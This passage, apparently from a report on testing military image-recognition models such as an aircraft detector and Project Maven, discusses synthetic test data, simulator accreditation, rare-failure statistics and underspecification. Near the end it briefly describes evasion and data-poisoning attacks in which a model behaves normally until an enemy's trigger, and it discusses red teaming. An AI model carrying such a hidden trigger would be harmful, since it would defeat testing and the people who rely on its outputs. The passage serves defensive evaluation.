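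Work on language models has had more success, partly because researchers could study how a model reaches an answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compared ways to predict which of a model's answers would be right after a change such as rewording the question. The model's confidence in its answer was a very good predictor in some tests and no better than guessing in others. A method based on the model's internal workings did best in 8 of 10 tests. This method requires access to those workings and some understanding of them, which a ministry may not have for a contractor's detector.

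No method of this kind can work for every shift. In the example of the captured tanks, the images and the model's outputs could be identical before and after the capture, so the unlabelled data would not reveal that the model's accuracy had fallen.

Labelling a small random sample is usually safer than relying on predictions made without labels. About 90 independent aircraft are enough to measure a recall of around 60% to within 10 percentage points. Analysts would have to search whole images to find the aircraft that the detector missed as well as those it found, but the result wouldn't depend on the detector's confidence. Predictions made without labels are more useful for deciding which field images to label first.

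### Project Maven in the snow

The figures for Maven in Air Force Times come from Bloomberg. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, gives the 84% for soldiers and about 60% for Maven as rates of identifying a tank rather than objects in general, and Maven's 30% as its rate in snow rather than in all bad weather. Both versions report a large drop in Maven's rate.

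Neither report gives the number of images, the sensors or the software version. The 84% for soldiers is an overall figure, and without the soldiers' score in snow, it's impossible to tell how much of the drop came from tanks being harder to see. Maven is unusually secret. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that its budget is classified and that it has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

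In October 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on experiments by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which was developing Maven's targeting software. An officer of the corps told the magazine that AI alone had a precision of 44% and people alone about 85%. When the AI showed people where to look, they exceeded 95%. These results can't be compared with the later 60% to show progress, because the tests may have used different targets and measures. They suggest that a recogniser with many false alarms can still help an analyst who checks its answers.

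Some evidence suggests that unfamiliarity contributed to Maven's trouble with snow. Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite images, had the algorithms retrained overnight, and began to find Russian vehicles. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that on another occasion soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

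However, the reports do not give a date for the test that produced the 30% figure. If it came before the retraining, missing snow images could explain much of the drop. If it came afterwards, either the retraining was insufficient or snow is hard for such software even with suitable training data. Testing the old and new versions on the same snow images could have settled this.

Manson says the Americans retrained the algorithms on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. More pictures of that column would have contained snow and tanks, but the training data would already have included those conditions. Images for testing the algorithms on conditions absent from the training data would have to come from somewhere else.

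## Adding simulated and synthetic data to real data

Nobody has real images of snow at a shallow viewing angle for the aircraft detector. The ministry could commission satellite images of northern airfields all winter or generate the missing images with software. Synthetic images can fill gaps in a test dataset, but a score on them is evidence of performance on real images only if somebody has compared the two kinds of image.

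### Reasons for making test images

Military image collections are often small and sensitive. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that many of the scenes show rare events or restricted equipment, and that public sources offer little variety. Other conditions are too dangerous or expensive to stage. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which sets the rules for simulation in operational testing, allows testers to simulate enemy equipment they cannot obtain and missions that are too large or unsafe to run for real. Testers cannot arrange to photograph an enemy's newest bomber in snow, for example, but an artist can build a three-dimensional model of it from the few photographs that exist.

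Testers can also change one condition at a time in a simulator. For the US Air Force's missile recogniser, they could have changed the angle while keeping the sensor and the number of missiles the same. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews such work at the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes. It reports that researchers have explored synthetic data much less for testing models than for training them.

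### Rendered, altered and generated images

A physics-based simulator starts from three-dimensional models of the aircraft and the airfield. The testers set the sunlight, the weather and the sensor, and the program calculates the light that reaches each pixel. The testers can set the viewing angle to the degree, and the labels are exact because they placed every aircraft. The images lack any detail that nobody modelled, such as tyre marks in the snow or a half-cleared taxiway. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which synthetic images varied less in fine detail than real ones, probably because their textures were too uniform.

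Testers can instead alter a real image. They can paste an aircraft onto a photograph of an empty airfield, use software to repaint a summer scene as winter, or add blur. The untouched parts keep the real sensor's noise and the location's real clutter. But a pasted aircraft may have the wrong shadow or too sharp an edge, and the detector may respond to that edge. Repainting a scene also leaves the viewing angle unchanged, so it would not give the team its missing shallow-angle images. Twenty altered versions of one photograph are near-duplicates, so the team should keep them on the same side of a split.

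A generative model produces a whole image from a description, such as "four transport planes on a snowy airfield". Many are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Generative models can produce varied, realistic-looking images cheaply, and some also accept an outline of the scene. However, they do not calculate the sunlight or the dimensions of the aircraft. The picture may contain three planes instead of four, or a shadow that points towards the sun, so a person has to check the labels. If the generative model's training data contained few military aircraft on snow, the details in its pictures may be wrong in ways that even an analyst would overlook.

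The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems counts modified real images as synthetic data. A test plan that must state which data are real should therefore list winter scenes made by altering real images as synthetic.

### Accrediting a simulator for a stated use

In US operational testing, simulated results can stand in for required live ones only after the operational test agency has accredited the simulator, which means officially accepting it for a stated use. On programmes that the Pentagon's operational test office oversees, that office can grant a waiver. The general policy, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), covers simulations and their associated data. For a simulator of snowy airfields, the procedure in Manual 5000.102 might look like this:

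1. The agency states the use, for example "estimating the detector's recall on snow at steep angles", and decides how much uncertainty it will accept.
2. The simulator's developers verify that the program does what they intended. For example, they check that the sun is in the right place for the date and that a 30-metre aircraft covers the right number of pixels.
3. The testers choose the conditions to vary and list any others that could affect the results.
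4. They collect real images in matching conditions, spread over as much of the intended range as possible. They calculate beforehand how many they need.
5. They compare the detector's results on the real and simulated images, and estimate both the random and the systematic errors.
6. The agency accredits the simulator for the conditions in which the results agree well enough, or refuses.

The Department of Defense forbids validating a simulator with the data used to create or fit it. If the developers adjusted the brightness of the simulated snow until it matched 40 photographs of one airfield, the testers need other photographs to validate the simulator.

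A simulator that is good for training can be bad for testing. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found adding variety often helped training more than adding realism. Some developers therefore randomise textures and lighting far beyond anything that occurs in practice. For example, training on purple runways may improve a detector's performance on grey ones, but the ministry does not need to measure its recall on purple ones.

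Trained models also make validation harder because, as the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook, they can be sensitive to features of the data that are irrelevant to people. An analyst's opinion that the simulated snow looks real is therefore weak evidence. A retrained detector may respond to different features, so the team should run it on the matched images again before relying on the earlier accreditation. When the guidebook came out, the department had no official guidance on accrediting either trained models or datasets.

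### Measuring the gap between simulated and real results

The most informative comparison pairs each real image with a rendering of the same scene. The team looks up the image's time, place, viewing angle and aircraft types, renders the scene to match, and runs the detector on both versions. If the team has no three-dimensional models, it could try to reconstruct the scenes from photographs, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) did for robot tests.

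The average difference between the real and simulated results is the simulator's bias. Comparing real and simulated images of the same scene in pairs also shows whether the detector fails on the same scenes in both versions, which two separate averages cannot show. A simulator could give the same overall recall as the real images even if the detector missed different aircraft in the simulated ones. The simulator would then not help identify difficult scenes.

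Comparing the images themselves is a weaker check. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of examples varies. If the results for real and synthetic images are very different, the synthetic ones are probably faulty, but similar results don't establish that the detector will perform equally well on both.

Few published studies compare a detector's scores on real and synthetic images of the same targets. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite one study that used simulation in place of real tests of object detectors and reproduced many of the trends in real performance. They add that such conclusions depend on how faithful the simulation is.

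Recent studies more often train a detector on simulated data and test it on real data. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor* (2025) did this for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Detectors trained only on data from CARLA, a driving simulator, did poorly on real recordings, and performance rose almost linearly with the share of real data in training. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) used simulated laser scans of traffic. Simulating the strength of the returning pulses had helped most in earlier tests, apparently on synthetic scans, but it made the detector worse on real ones. Further training on only 400 real frames almost closed the gap. These results show that differences between simulated and real data can greatly affect a detector, but they do not measure how wrong a test score from simulated data would be.

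Robotics provides better paired evidence. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and repeated the trials in a simulator with models of the same objects. The arm's controllers were trained models that used camera images, so the problem resembles the aircraft detector's. For one controller, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For another, it was 0.59 with four starting positions, but about −0.05 when the researchers left out the hardest position.

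The simulator apparently distinguished the hard position from the easier ones but did not predict which of the easier attempts would fail. Similarly, if a simulator makes aircraft harder to detect in snow than on grass, its results may correlate with real ones over the whole test set but be useless for predicting which aircraft the detector will miss in snow.

### Combining a few real tests with many simulated ones

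If simulated results correlate with real ones, a team can run fewer expensive real tests. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating everything from rough simulations to field trials as one "body of evidence". The team would record each test's fidelity, meaning how accurately it represented the system and its surroundings. One example uses a drone's original video and two blurred versions of it as three levels of fidelity. The paper sets out a programme of work but gives no formula for combining the results into one estimate.

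Several of the same researchers then developed a way to choose the next test. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, give each requirement a probability *P* that the system meets it. They measure the uncertainty as

−*P* log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*)

which is 1 when *P* is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. A program chooses the next test by weighing uncertainty against cost, and the team updates *P* with Bayes' rule. Testing stops when the uncertainty falls below 0.01, which means that the team is about 99.9% sure either way. In an experiment with an object detector on a car driving through a roundabout, the method reduced the cost of testing by 41%.

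That saving is worthwhile only if the probabilities are right. If the team overestimates how closely a cheap simulation matches reality, repeated simulated successes will push *P* towards 100% even if the detector fails on real images. One requirement in the experiment was average confidence above 80%, but the missile recogniser showed that confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy.

Two related statistical methods use paired tests to correct for the simulator's bias. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied control variates to self-driving cars and walking robots. Badithela and colleagues used prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues had published in 2023. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes the way prediction-powered inference reduces uncertainty as a direct instance of control variates. One formula covers the basic version of both:

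estimated recall = R + β × (S_extra − S_paired)

R is the recall on the real images, S_paired is the recall on simulated versions of the same scenes, and S_extra is the recall on many other simulated scenes. The weight β determines how much the simulated results affect the estimate. Basic prediction-powered inference sets β to 1, while the control-variate method uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

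Suppose the aircraft detector finds 30 of the 50 real aircraft in snow, as before. The team renders the same 50 aircraft, and the detector finds 40. The simulated score is 20 percentage points too high, perhaps because the simulated snow is too smooth.

| | Found in simulated image | Missed in simulated image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real image | 29 | 1 |
| Missed in real image | 11 | 9 |

The team then renders 2,000 more aircraft in snow, and the detector finds 1,640, or 82%. With β = 1, the estimated recall is 60% + (82% − 80%) = 62%.

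The simulator's bias cancels out because it affects both simulated scores. If smoother snow raised both by another 10 points, the estimate would still be 62%. The remaining two-point difference suggests that the 50 real scenes were slightly harder than average, so the formula raises the real score a little.

| Method | Estimated recall | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 extra simulated aircraft alone | 82% | ±1.7 points |
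| Real and extra simulated aircraft pooled | 81% | ±1.7 points |
| 50 real aircraft alone | 60% | ±13.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, β = 1 | 62% | ±12.5 points |
| Control variates, β = 0.61 | 61% | ±11.7 points |

The estimates in the first two rows look precise but are about 20 points too high. Using the pairs removes the bias, but the resulting estimate is only slightly more precise than one from the real images alone. With the best β, the 50 pairs give about the same precision as 67 real aircraft. All these margins assume that the aircraft are independent, so they would be wider if the aircraft came from a few satellite passes.

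The improvement depends mainly on the correlation between real and simulated results, ρ. Luo and colleagues show that, with the best β, the variance of the estimate equals the variance from the real tests alone multiplied by

1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*)

for *n* pairs and *k* extra simulations. In the example, ρ is 0.51, so the simulations remove about a quarter of the variance. Another million simulated aircraft would hardly help, because the factor cannot fall below 1 − ρ². If the correlation were 0.9, the same 50 pairs could be worth up to about 260 real aircraft.

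In the robot tests, Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired trials at a time. They saved more than 25% of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72, more than 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was −0.05. They had adjusted the simulated lighting to make the robot succeed as often as possible. This would bias the results of a simulator used on its own, but the paired trials correct for it.

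The method assumes that the real scenes are a random sample of all the scenes the team simulates. The robot experiment met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from other collections. To meet it, the aircraft detector's team could list the scenes first and then choose at random which ones to photograph. If the team photographed only the airfields that were easiest to reach, the correction might be wrong for the rest.

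When the correlation is low, Luo and colleagues fit a second model that predicts the real result from the simulated result and features of the scene. The team cannot reuse the pairs that trained this model for the estimate, so the model helps only if it improves the correlation enough to make up for losing them. The methods estimate only average performance, not the worst cases.

### Conditions without real images

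The pairs cannot correct the simulator's bias in a condition for which there are no real images. Suppose all 50 pairs show aircraft at a steep angle, but half the aircraft on snow will appear at a shallow angle. In the extra simulations, the detector finds 82% of the aircraft at a steep angle and 70% at a shallow angle, for an average of 76%. A team could still put the numbers into the formula and get 60% + (76% − 80%) = 56%.

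That result depends on the simulated score being 20 points too high at both angles. If the true recall were 62% at a steep angle and 20% at a shallow one, the average would be 41%, and the team could not detect the error from its data. Running more simulations would only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

The Department of Defense allows testers to use physical laws to extend results to conditions without live data, as long as they quantify the uncertainty. An engineer can calculate how long a shadow will be at a new sun angle, but no comparable law predicts how the detector will respond to it. The department also warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation. A footnote in the department's guidebook goes further and rules out validation by the usual methods where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, which reasonably describes a trained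 model in unfamiliar conditions.

Simulated images of such a condition are still useful for deciding what to test next. If the detector misses most of the simulated aircraft at a shallow angle, the ministry has a good reason to buy real images before the winter ends. Even images of 20 real aircraft would allow a rough correction, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. But a high simulated score would not justify using the detector in that condition without testing it on real images.

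### One generator for both training and test data

If the contractor and the testers use the same generator, a fault in it can raise the test score. For example, if every synthetic bomber has a slightly sharper outline than a real one, a detector trained on these images can learn to recognise bombers by that sharpness. It will then do well on new images from the same generator but may miss real bombers. The shared backgrounds in the MSTAR radar images had a similar effect.

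Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a little real training data may help so much because it corrects shortcuts based on such artefacts. The simulated pulse strength in *Synth It Like KITTI* could be another example, since its benefit disappeared on real scans.

Information about the test can also leak through a generator. If somebody fits a generative model to the independent test images and the contractor uses it to make training data, the detector can learn about the test without training on any test images. A generator fitted instead to the contractor's training images will mostly produce variations on familiar scenes, which are a poor test of unfamiliar conditions.

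The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends independent, government-owned simulators. For the aircraft detector, the government could build its own models of aircraft and airfields and withhold them from the contractor. Two separate generators may still share a fault if both rely on the same commercial aircraft models or the same pretrained image generator. The test team should therefore record each generator's version and source material, as well as mark the images as synthetic.

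The team can also compare the detector's recall on the contractor's synthetic images, the government's synthetic images and real images of the same scenes. Suppose the results are 95%, 75% and 62%. The drop from 95% to 75% suggests that the detector has learned something specific to the contractor's generator, although the government's images may just be harder. Without the real images, the team would have missed the further drop to 62%.

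## What tests on datasets cannot show

Suppose the aircraft detector's independent test dataset contains only real images from many flights and sites, and the contractor has never seen them. Every listed combination of conditions appears often enough to give a narrow confidence interval, and the detector finds 95% of the aircraft in each. The ministry would then have a good estimate of average performance on images like these, but would know much less about particular images that fall between the tested conditions, or about errors too rare to appear in the test.

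### Performance between tested points

Testers of physical equipment often rely on design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a few test conditions and estimating what happens between them. To test a radar, for example, they might measure its range at three heights and three levels of rain, fit a smooth surface to the nine results, and use it to estimate the range for combinations in between. This works if the response is continuous and the scatter at the tested points is a fair guide to the errors elsewhere. Trained models may not meet either condition. The Department of Defense therefore warns in its 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems that these methods tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are and fail to find their worst behaviour.

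A neural network's score usually changes continuously with the input, but it can change very steeply. The threshold can also turn a small change in the score into a different answer. If the aircraft detector marks every tile with a score above 0.5, it misses an aircraft when the tile's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

Suppose the team tests viewing angles of 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°, and recall falls gently from 95% to 90%. A smooth curve through these results gives a recall of about 93% at 25°, but the detector might still miss every aircraft in a band 2° wide somewhere between 10° and 40°. There is about a 20% chance that one of the tested angles lies in that band. If the failure also requires a similarly narrow range of sun heights and of resolutions, a regular grid of tests has less than a 1% chance of hitting it.

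This problem is older than machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that digital systems respond discontinuously to their inputs, and that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. A reviewer can often find such a discontinuity in a conventional program by reading the code, but a trained model has no line of code that shows where it is. If a line of a conventional program treats angles above 25° differently, for example, testers can try 24.9° and 25.1°.

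The argument does not apply to an average measured on a random sample. A binomial confidence interval does not assume smoothness, so it is valid however erratic the detector is, provided that the test images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the mission. If the mission's viewing angles were spread evenly over 40°, a 2° band of total failure would lower recall by about 5 points, and a large random sample would reflect that loss. The team should therefore choose angles at random within each level instead of repeating the same few, so that it can trust the average without knowing where the failures are.

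Tests on datasets cannot establish a model's worst-case performance, because no sample can rule out a narrow band of inputs on which the model fails. A tester who finds such a failure during a flight may be unable to reproduce it, because a second flight never produces exactly the same pixels.

### Searching for failures

An adversarial search looks for such failures. It might start with a simulated aircraft that the detector finds with a fairly low score, vary the sun, the angle and the haze slightly, keep the version with the lowest score, and repeat. It can reach a narrow region of failure with far fewer tests than a grid would need.

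According to the Department of Defense, the existing tools for this kind of automated search all assume that testers have an accredited simulator. A failure in simulation may be an artefact of the simulator, so the team has to confirm it on real images. The search also cannot give a failure rate, because its tests are not a random sample. If it finds no failures, the detector may be sound, or the program may have searched in the wrong place.

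Searches on real images also need labels, which are expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids some of that cost. Testers may not know the right answer for an image, but they know how altering the image should affect the answer. For example, turning a satellite image by 5° should not change the number of aircraft the detector finds. A team could run this check on a million unlabelled images and look only at those where the count changed. The check finds only inconsistency, so a detector that misses the same white aircraft in both versions would pass.

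### Proving bounds on a network's output

Formal verification can rule out failures in a whole region of inputs, including points that nobody tested. As a toy example, suppose a network marks an aircraft when the score 3*a* − 2*b* is above 0.8, where *a* is the brightness of a wing and *b* is the brightness of the ground, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test image *a* is 0.55 and *b* is 0.25, which gives a score of 1.15. If haze can change each value by up to 0.05, *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.2 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is then 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the network marks the aircraft for all of the infinitely many combinations in these ranges.

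A real network has many layers, and a verification program has to calculate such ranges for every layer. Simple methods assume the worst case at every step, even though these worst cases may not be able to occur together. The calculated range then becomes wider than the true one, and the program can fail to prove a true claim. Exact methods avoid this but need much more computing time.

The Department of Defense cites a tool called Neurify, which verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. That result dates from 2018, so it is a poor guide to the largest network that today's tools can handle. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while many fielded models use low-precision numbers to save power and memory. Rounding errors can add up from layer to layer, so a proof with a very small margin might not hold on the actual hardware.

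The main problem with proofs for an image detector is stating what to prove, and larger networks and faster tools would not solve it. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains an aircraft". A team can prove that the detector still finds the aircraft in test image 217 if no pixel changes by more than a few brightness levels. That proof does not cover the same aircraft seen from another angle, which changes most of the pixels a great deal. Proofs are more useful for a network with a few physical inputs. For a model that controls a drone from its height and speed, engineers could state the rule "never command a descent below 50 metres" and check it over the entire range of both inputs.

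Even a correct proof applies only to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. If a drone's height sensor ices up, the network may behave exactly as proved and still fly the drone into the ground. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this mismatch a more fundamental problem than mistakes in the proofs, which better techniques could reduce. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

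### Rare failures

Suppose the force wants to use the detector's aircraft types when it selects targets, and requires that the detector mistake a civilian airliner for a bomber at most once in 10,000 airliners. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

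This "rule of three" is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who claimed that a new kind of operation had no deaths or complications. An upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the detector's error rate requires about 30,000 airliners without an error.

A detector that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. The table shows how many trials the team needs if it allows one or two errors, and how likely each of two acceptable detectors is to pass.

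| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

These trials must all be independent. If each satellite pass shows 20 airliners and the correlation between results in a pass is 0.2, as in the earlier example, a test would need roughly 144,000 airliners from 7,200 passes to be equivalent to 30,000 independent trials.

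The classic papers on this limit concern aircraft software, where the requirements are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 114 years.

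Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. Showing that it will probably last a billion hours therefore takes about a billion hours of failure-free running.

Fixing errors as they appear does not avoid the problem, because frequent errors appear first, leaving the rare ones. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after its first repair to less than 0.1% after its sixth. Even if the failure rate had kept falling at that pace, the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. This comparison is optimistic for a trained model, since retraining it to correct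 one error can introduce others.

Road vehicles fall between the detector and the airliner. In the United States, about 1.09 people die in crashes per 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years.

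### Labels, prior evidence and backups

Unlike flight software, an image detector can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli acknowledged this exception. If a system receives one input a day but testers can try one every tenth of a second, they could check even the one-in-a-billion requirement in about 16 months. At that speed, the aircraft detector would process 30,000 images in 50 minutes.

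The difficulty then becomes labelling the images correctly. At two minutes per image, labelling 30,000 images takes 1,000 hours. The labels must also be more reliable than the detector. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the dataset contains about 30 wrong labels, while a detector exactly at the permitted limit would make only 3 errors. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that when simulation lets testers run enormous numbers of tests, confidence in the result depends mainly on whether the test equipment and the pass-or-fail judgements are trustworthy.

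Critics often object that the rule of three ignores everything the team knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should put all their information into a Bayesian prior. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, raises the same objection to the RAND calculation. It argues that nobody would develop a self-driving car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. But it also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

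The objection is right in principle, but a prior can only help as much as the evidence behind it. If the ministry's earlier evidence were worth 20,000 error-free trials, 10,000 new ones would be enough to reach the bound of 1 in 10,000, but someone would have to justify the figure of 20,000. Good scores on other aircraft types would not justify it, and neither would the contractor's record on earlier models, unless there were a great many such models. In one of their examples, Littlewood and Strigini found that a team that tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million must essentially believe that claim before testing starts.

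Another objection, which matters more in practice, is that the rule becomes more pessimistic when analysts combine several bounds, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose the team lists ten dangerous kinds of error and sees none of them in 30,000 trials. Each kind has an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, and adding the ten gives 1 in 1,000. But the team saw no dangerous errors at all, so it should apply the rule once to the total, which gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 for all ten kinds together.

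Engineers often back up an unreliable part with a second one. If two detectors each mistake 1% of airliners for bombers, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same airliner once in 10,000. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because some images are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of the images are difficult, and each detector independently errs on 10% of those and on none of the rest. Each still has an error rate of 1%, but both are wrong on one image in 1,000, ten times the rate for fully independent errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments with separately written programs in which a second version improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the errors were independent.

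A related design, called runtime assurance, pairs the trained model with a monitor and a simpler backup. The monitor switches to the backup when the input looks unlike the training data or when a tiny change in the input would change the output. If the model errs on 1 in 1,000 images, the monitor catches 90% of those errors, and the backup is always correct, the error rate falls to 1 in 10,000.

The ministry must still verify the 90%, which, like the earlier recall requirement, takes at least 29 cases without a miss. Collecting 29 of the detector's errors takes about 29,000 random images, so testing the monitor takes almost as many images as testing the error rate directly. An adversarial search could find errors faster, but they might be easier or harder for the monitor to catch than the errors that occur in use.

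The limit to what tests can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever proposed a fixed limit. A well-funded programme could probably demonstrate an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for the aircraft detector, since this takes about 3,000 independent trials. A rate of 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials, with labels accurate enough to judge them.

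### Models with equal scores

Two models can score about the same on a test dataset and still behave differently in use. Many sets of parameters usually fit the training data about equally well, and which set training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the training method do not specify a single model.

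In the best-known experiments, reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On the standard test set, accuracy averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation between copies of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers found a similar pattern in models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs, where copies that scored alike on images from familiar types of camera differed more on images from a type absent from the training data.

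The pixelated photographs are an extreme case, since every copy did badly on them and the copies' results varied much less on the other alterations. But the WILDS results for tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital also varied considerably between training runs.

When a ministry buys one fixed model, the tests apply to the parameters it will receive, so random variation between training runs is not itself a danger. It is dangerous, however, to assume that the test score determines how the model will behave in conditions the test did not cover. If two bidders' detectors both find 95% of the aircraft in temperate terrain, one may find 80% in snow and the other 60%. A stress test with snow images would reveal the difference, but only if the team thinks of snow, and it cannot test for a factor that nobody has listed or recorded.

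Training several copies can help find such factors. The contractor could train ten versions of the detector with different seeds, and the testers could run all ten on unlabelled images from the field. If the versions disagree on an image, the training data did not determine the answer. If many of these images show wet runways, the team knows to label images of wet runways next. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all ten may have learned the same shortcut, as the MSTAR classifiers probably did with the clutter around the vehicles.

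### Explanations of a model's answers

Explanation methods are meant to show whether a model gives the right answer for the right reason. The Department of Defense considers this important because test cases are few compared with the possible inputs, so a model may get them right by luck. Two of the methods that it describes need only a finished model:

- A **saliency map** shows how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. If the brightest pixels on the map are on the snow beside a bomber, the detector may be using snow to recognise bombers.
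- **LIME**, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many altered copies of one image, for instance by hiding different parts of it. It records the model's score for each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The coefficients estimate how much each part of the image contributed. LIME does not need access to the model's parameters, so a tester can use it on a contractor's sealed product.

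Both methods can reveal a shortcut that a high score hides, and they help the team decide what to test next. If LIME gives the snow a large weight, the team can collect images of bombers on grass.

However, each explanation applies only to one image and its close neighbours, so even a thousand sensible explanations do not rule out a bad reason for the next answer. LIME also fits a straight-line formula to a model whose output may jump, and it is least reliable around those jumps, where testers most need it. As with the radar images without clutter, a low score on an image with hidden parts may only reflect how unusual the image is.

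According to the Department of Defense, theory about how trained models work has not yet produced practical tools for mapping the conditions in which a model performs acceptably. Explanations of how a model works can therefore help find faults, but they are weak evidence that a good test score will hold in new conditions.

### Inputs chosen by an enemy

Every confidence interval so far assumes that the inputs in use come from the same source as the inputs in the test. An enemy can break this assumption. If the detector misses one kind of scene that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test images, its measured recall barely falls. But an enemy who discovers this can recreate that kind of scene at every airfield, and the detector will then miss every aircraft. The measured recall was correct for the mix of scenes in the test, but it no longer applies once an enemy chooses the scenes.

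In an evasion attack, the enemy leaves the model alone and presents it with inputs that it gets wrong. In a poisoning attack, the enemy tampers with the training data so that the model learns something the enemy can use later. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that datasets anyone can download or contribute to are one possible route. A poisoned model may score normally on every test dataset, because the harmful behaviour need not appear until the enemy triggers it. A dataset that the government keeps secret does not protect against this unless it happens to include the trigger.

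Evaluators usually address these limits with a red team, a group of specialists who play the enemy. Smith and colleagues, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, propose that the team examine the computers and data links around the model, the model's performance on unfamiliar inputs, and its resistance to attacks designed for trained models. They include the computers and data links because an attacker who can replace the stored model or change its settings doesn't need a more sophisticated attack. They also want the team to be independent of the developers, protected from retribution and, where possible, given access to the training data and design decisions.

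A red team can demonstrate a weakness, but if it finds none, that shows only that these people did not succeed with the time and access they had. Formal bounds give stronger assurance against small changes to an image, because they hold no matter who makes the change. They do not cover an enemy who repaints an aircraft or parks it somewhere unusual.

A real enemy may be unable to exploit an obscure weakness that a red team finds. The enemy must first discover it, usually without access to the detector, and then trigger it outdoors, where the light and viewing angle keep changing. Moving the aircraft into a hangar is simpler and also works against human analysts. The test report should therefore state what the red team assumed about the enemy's knowledge and access, so that commanders can judge whether a real opponent could exploit the same weakness.

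### The model inside a system

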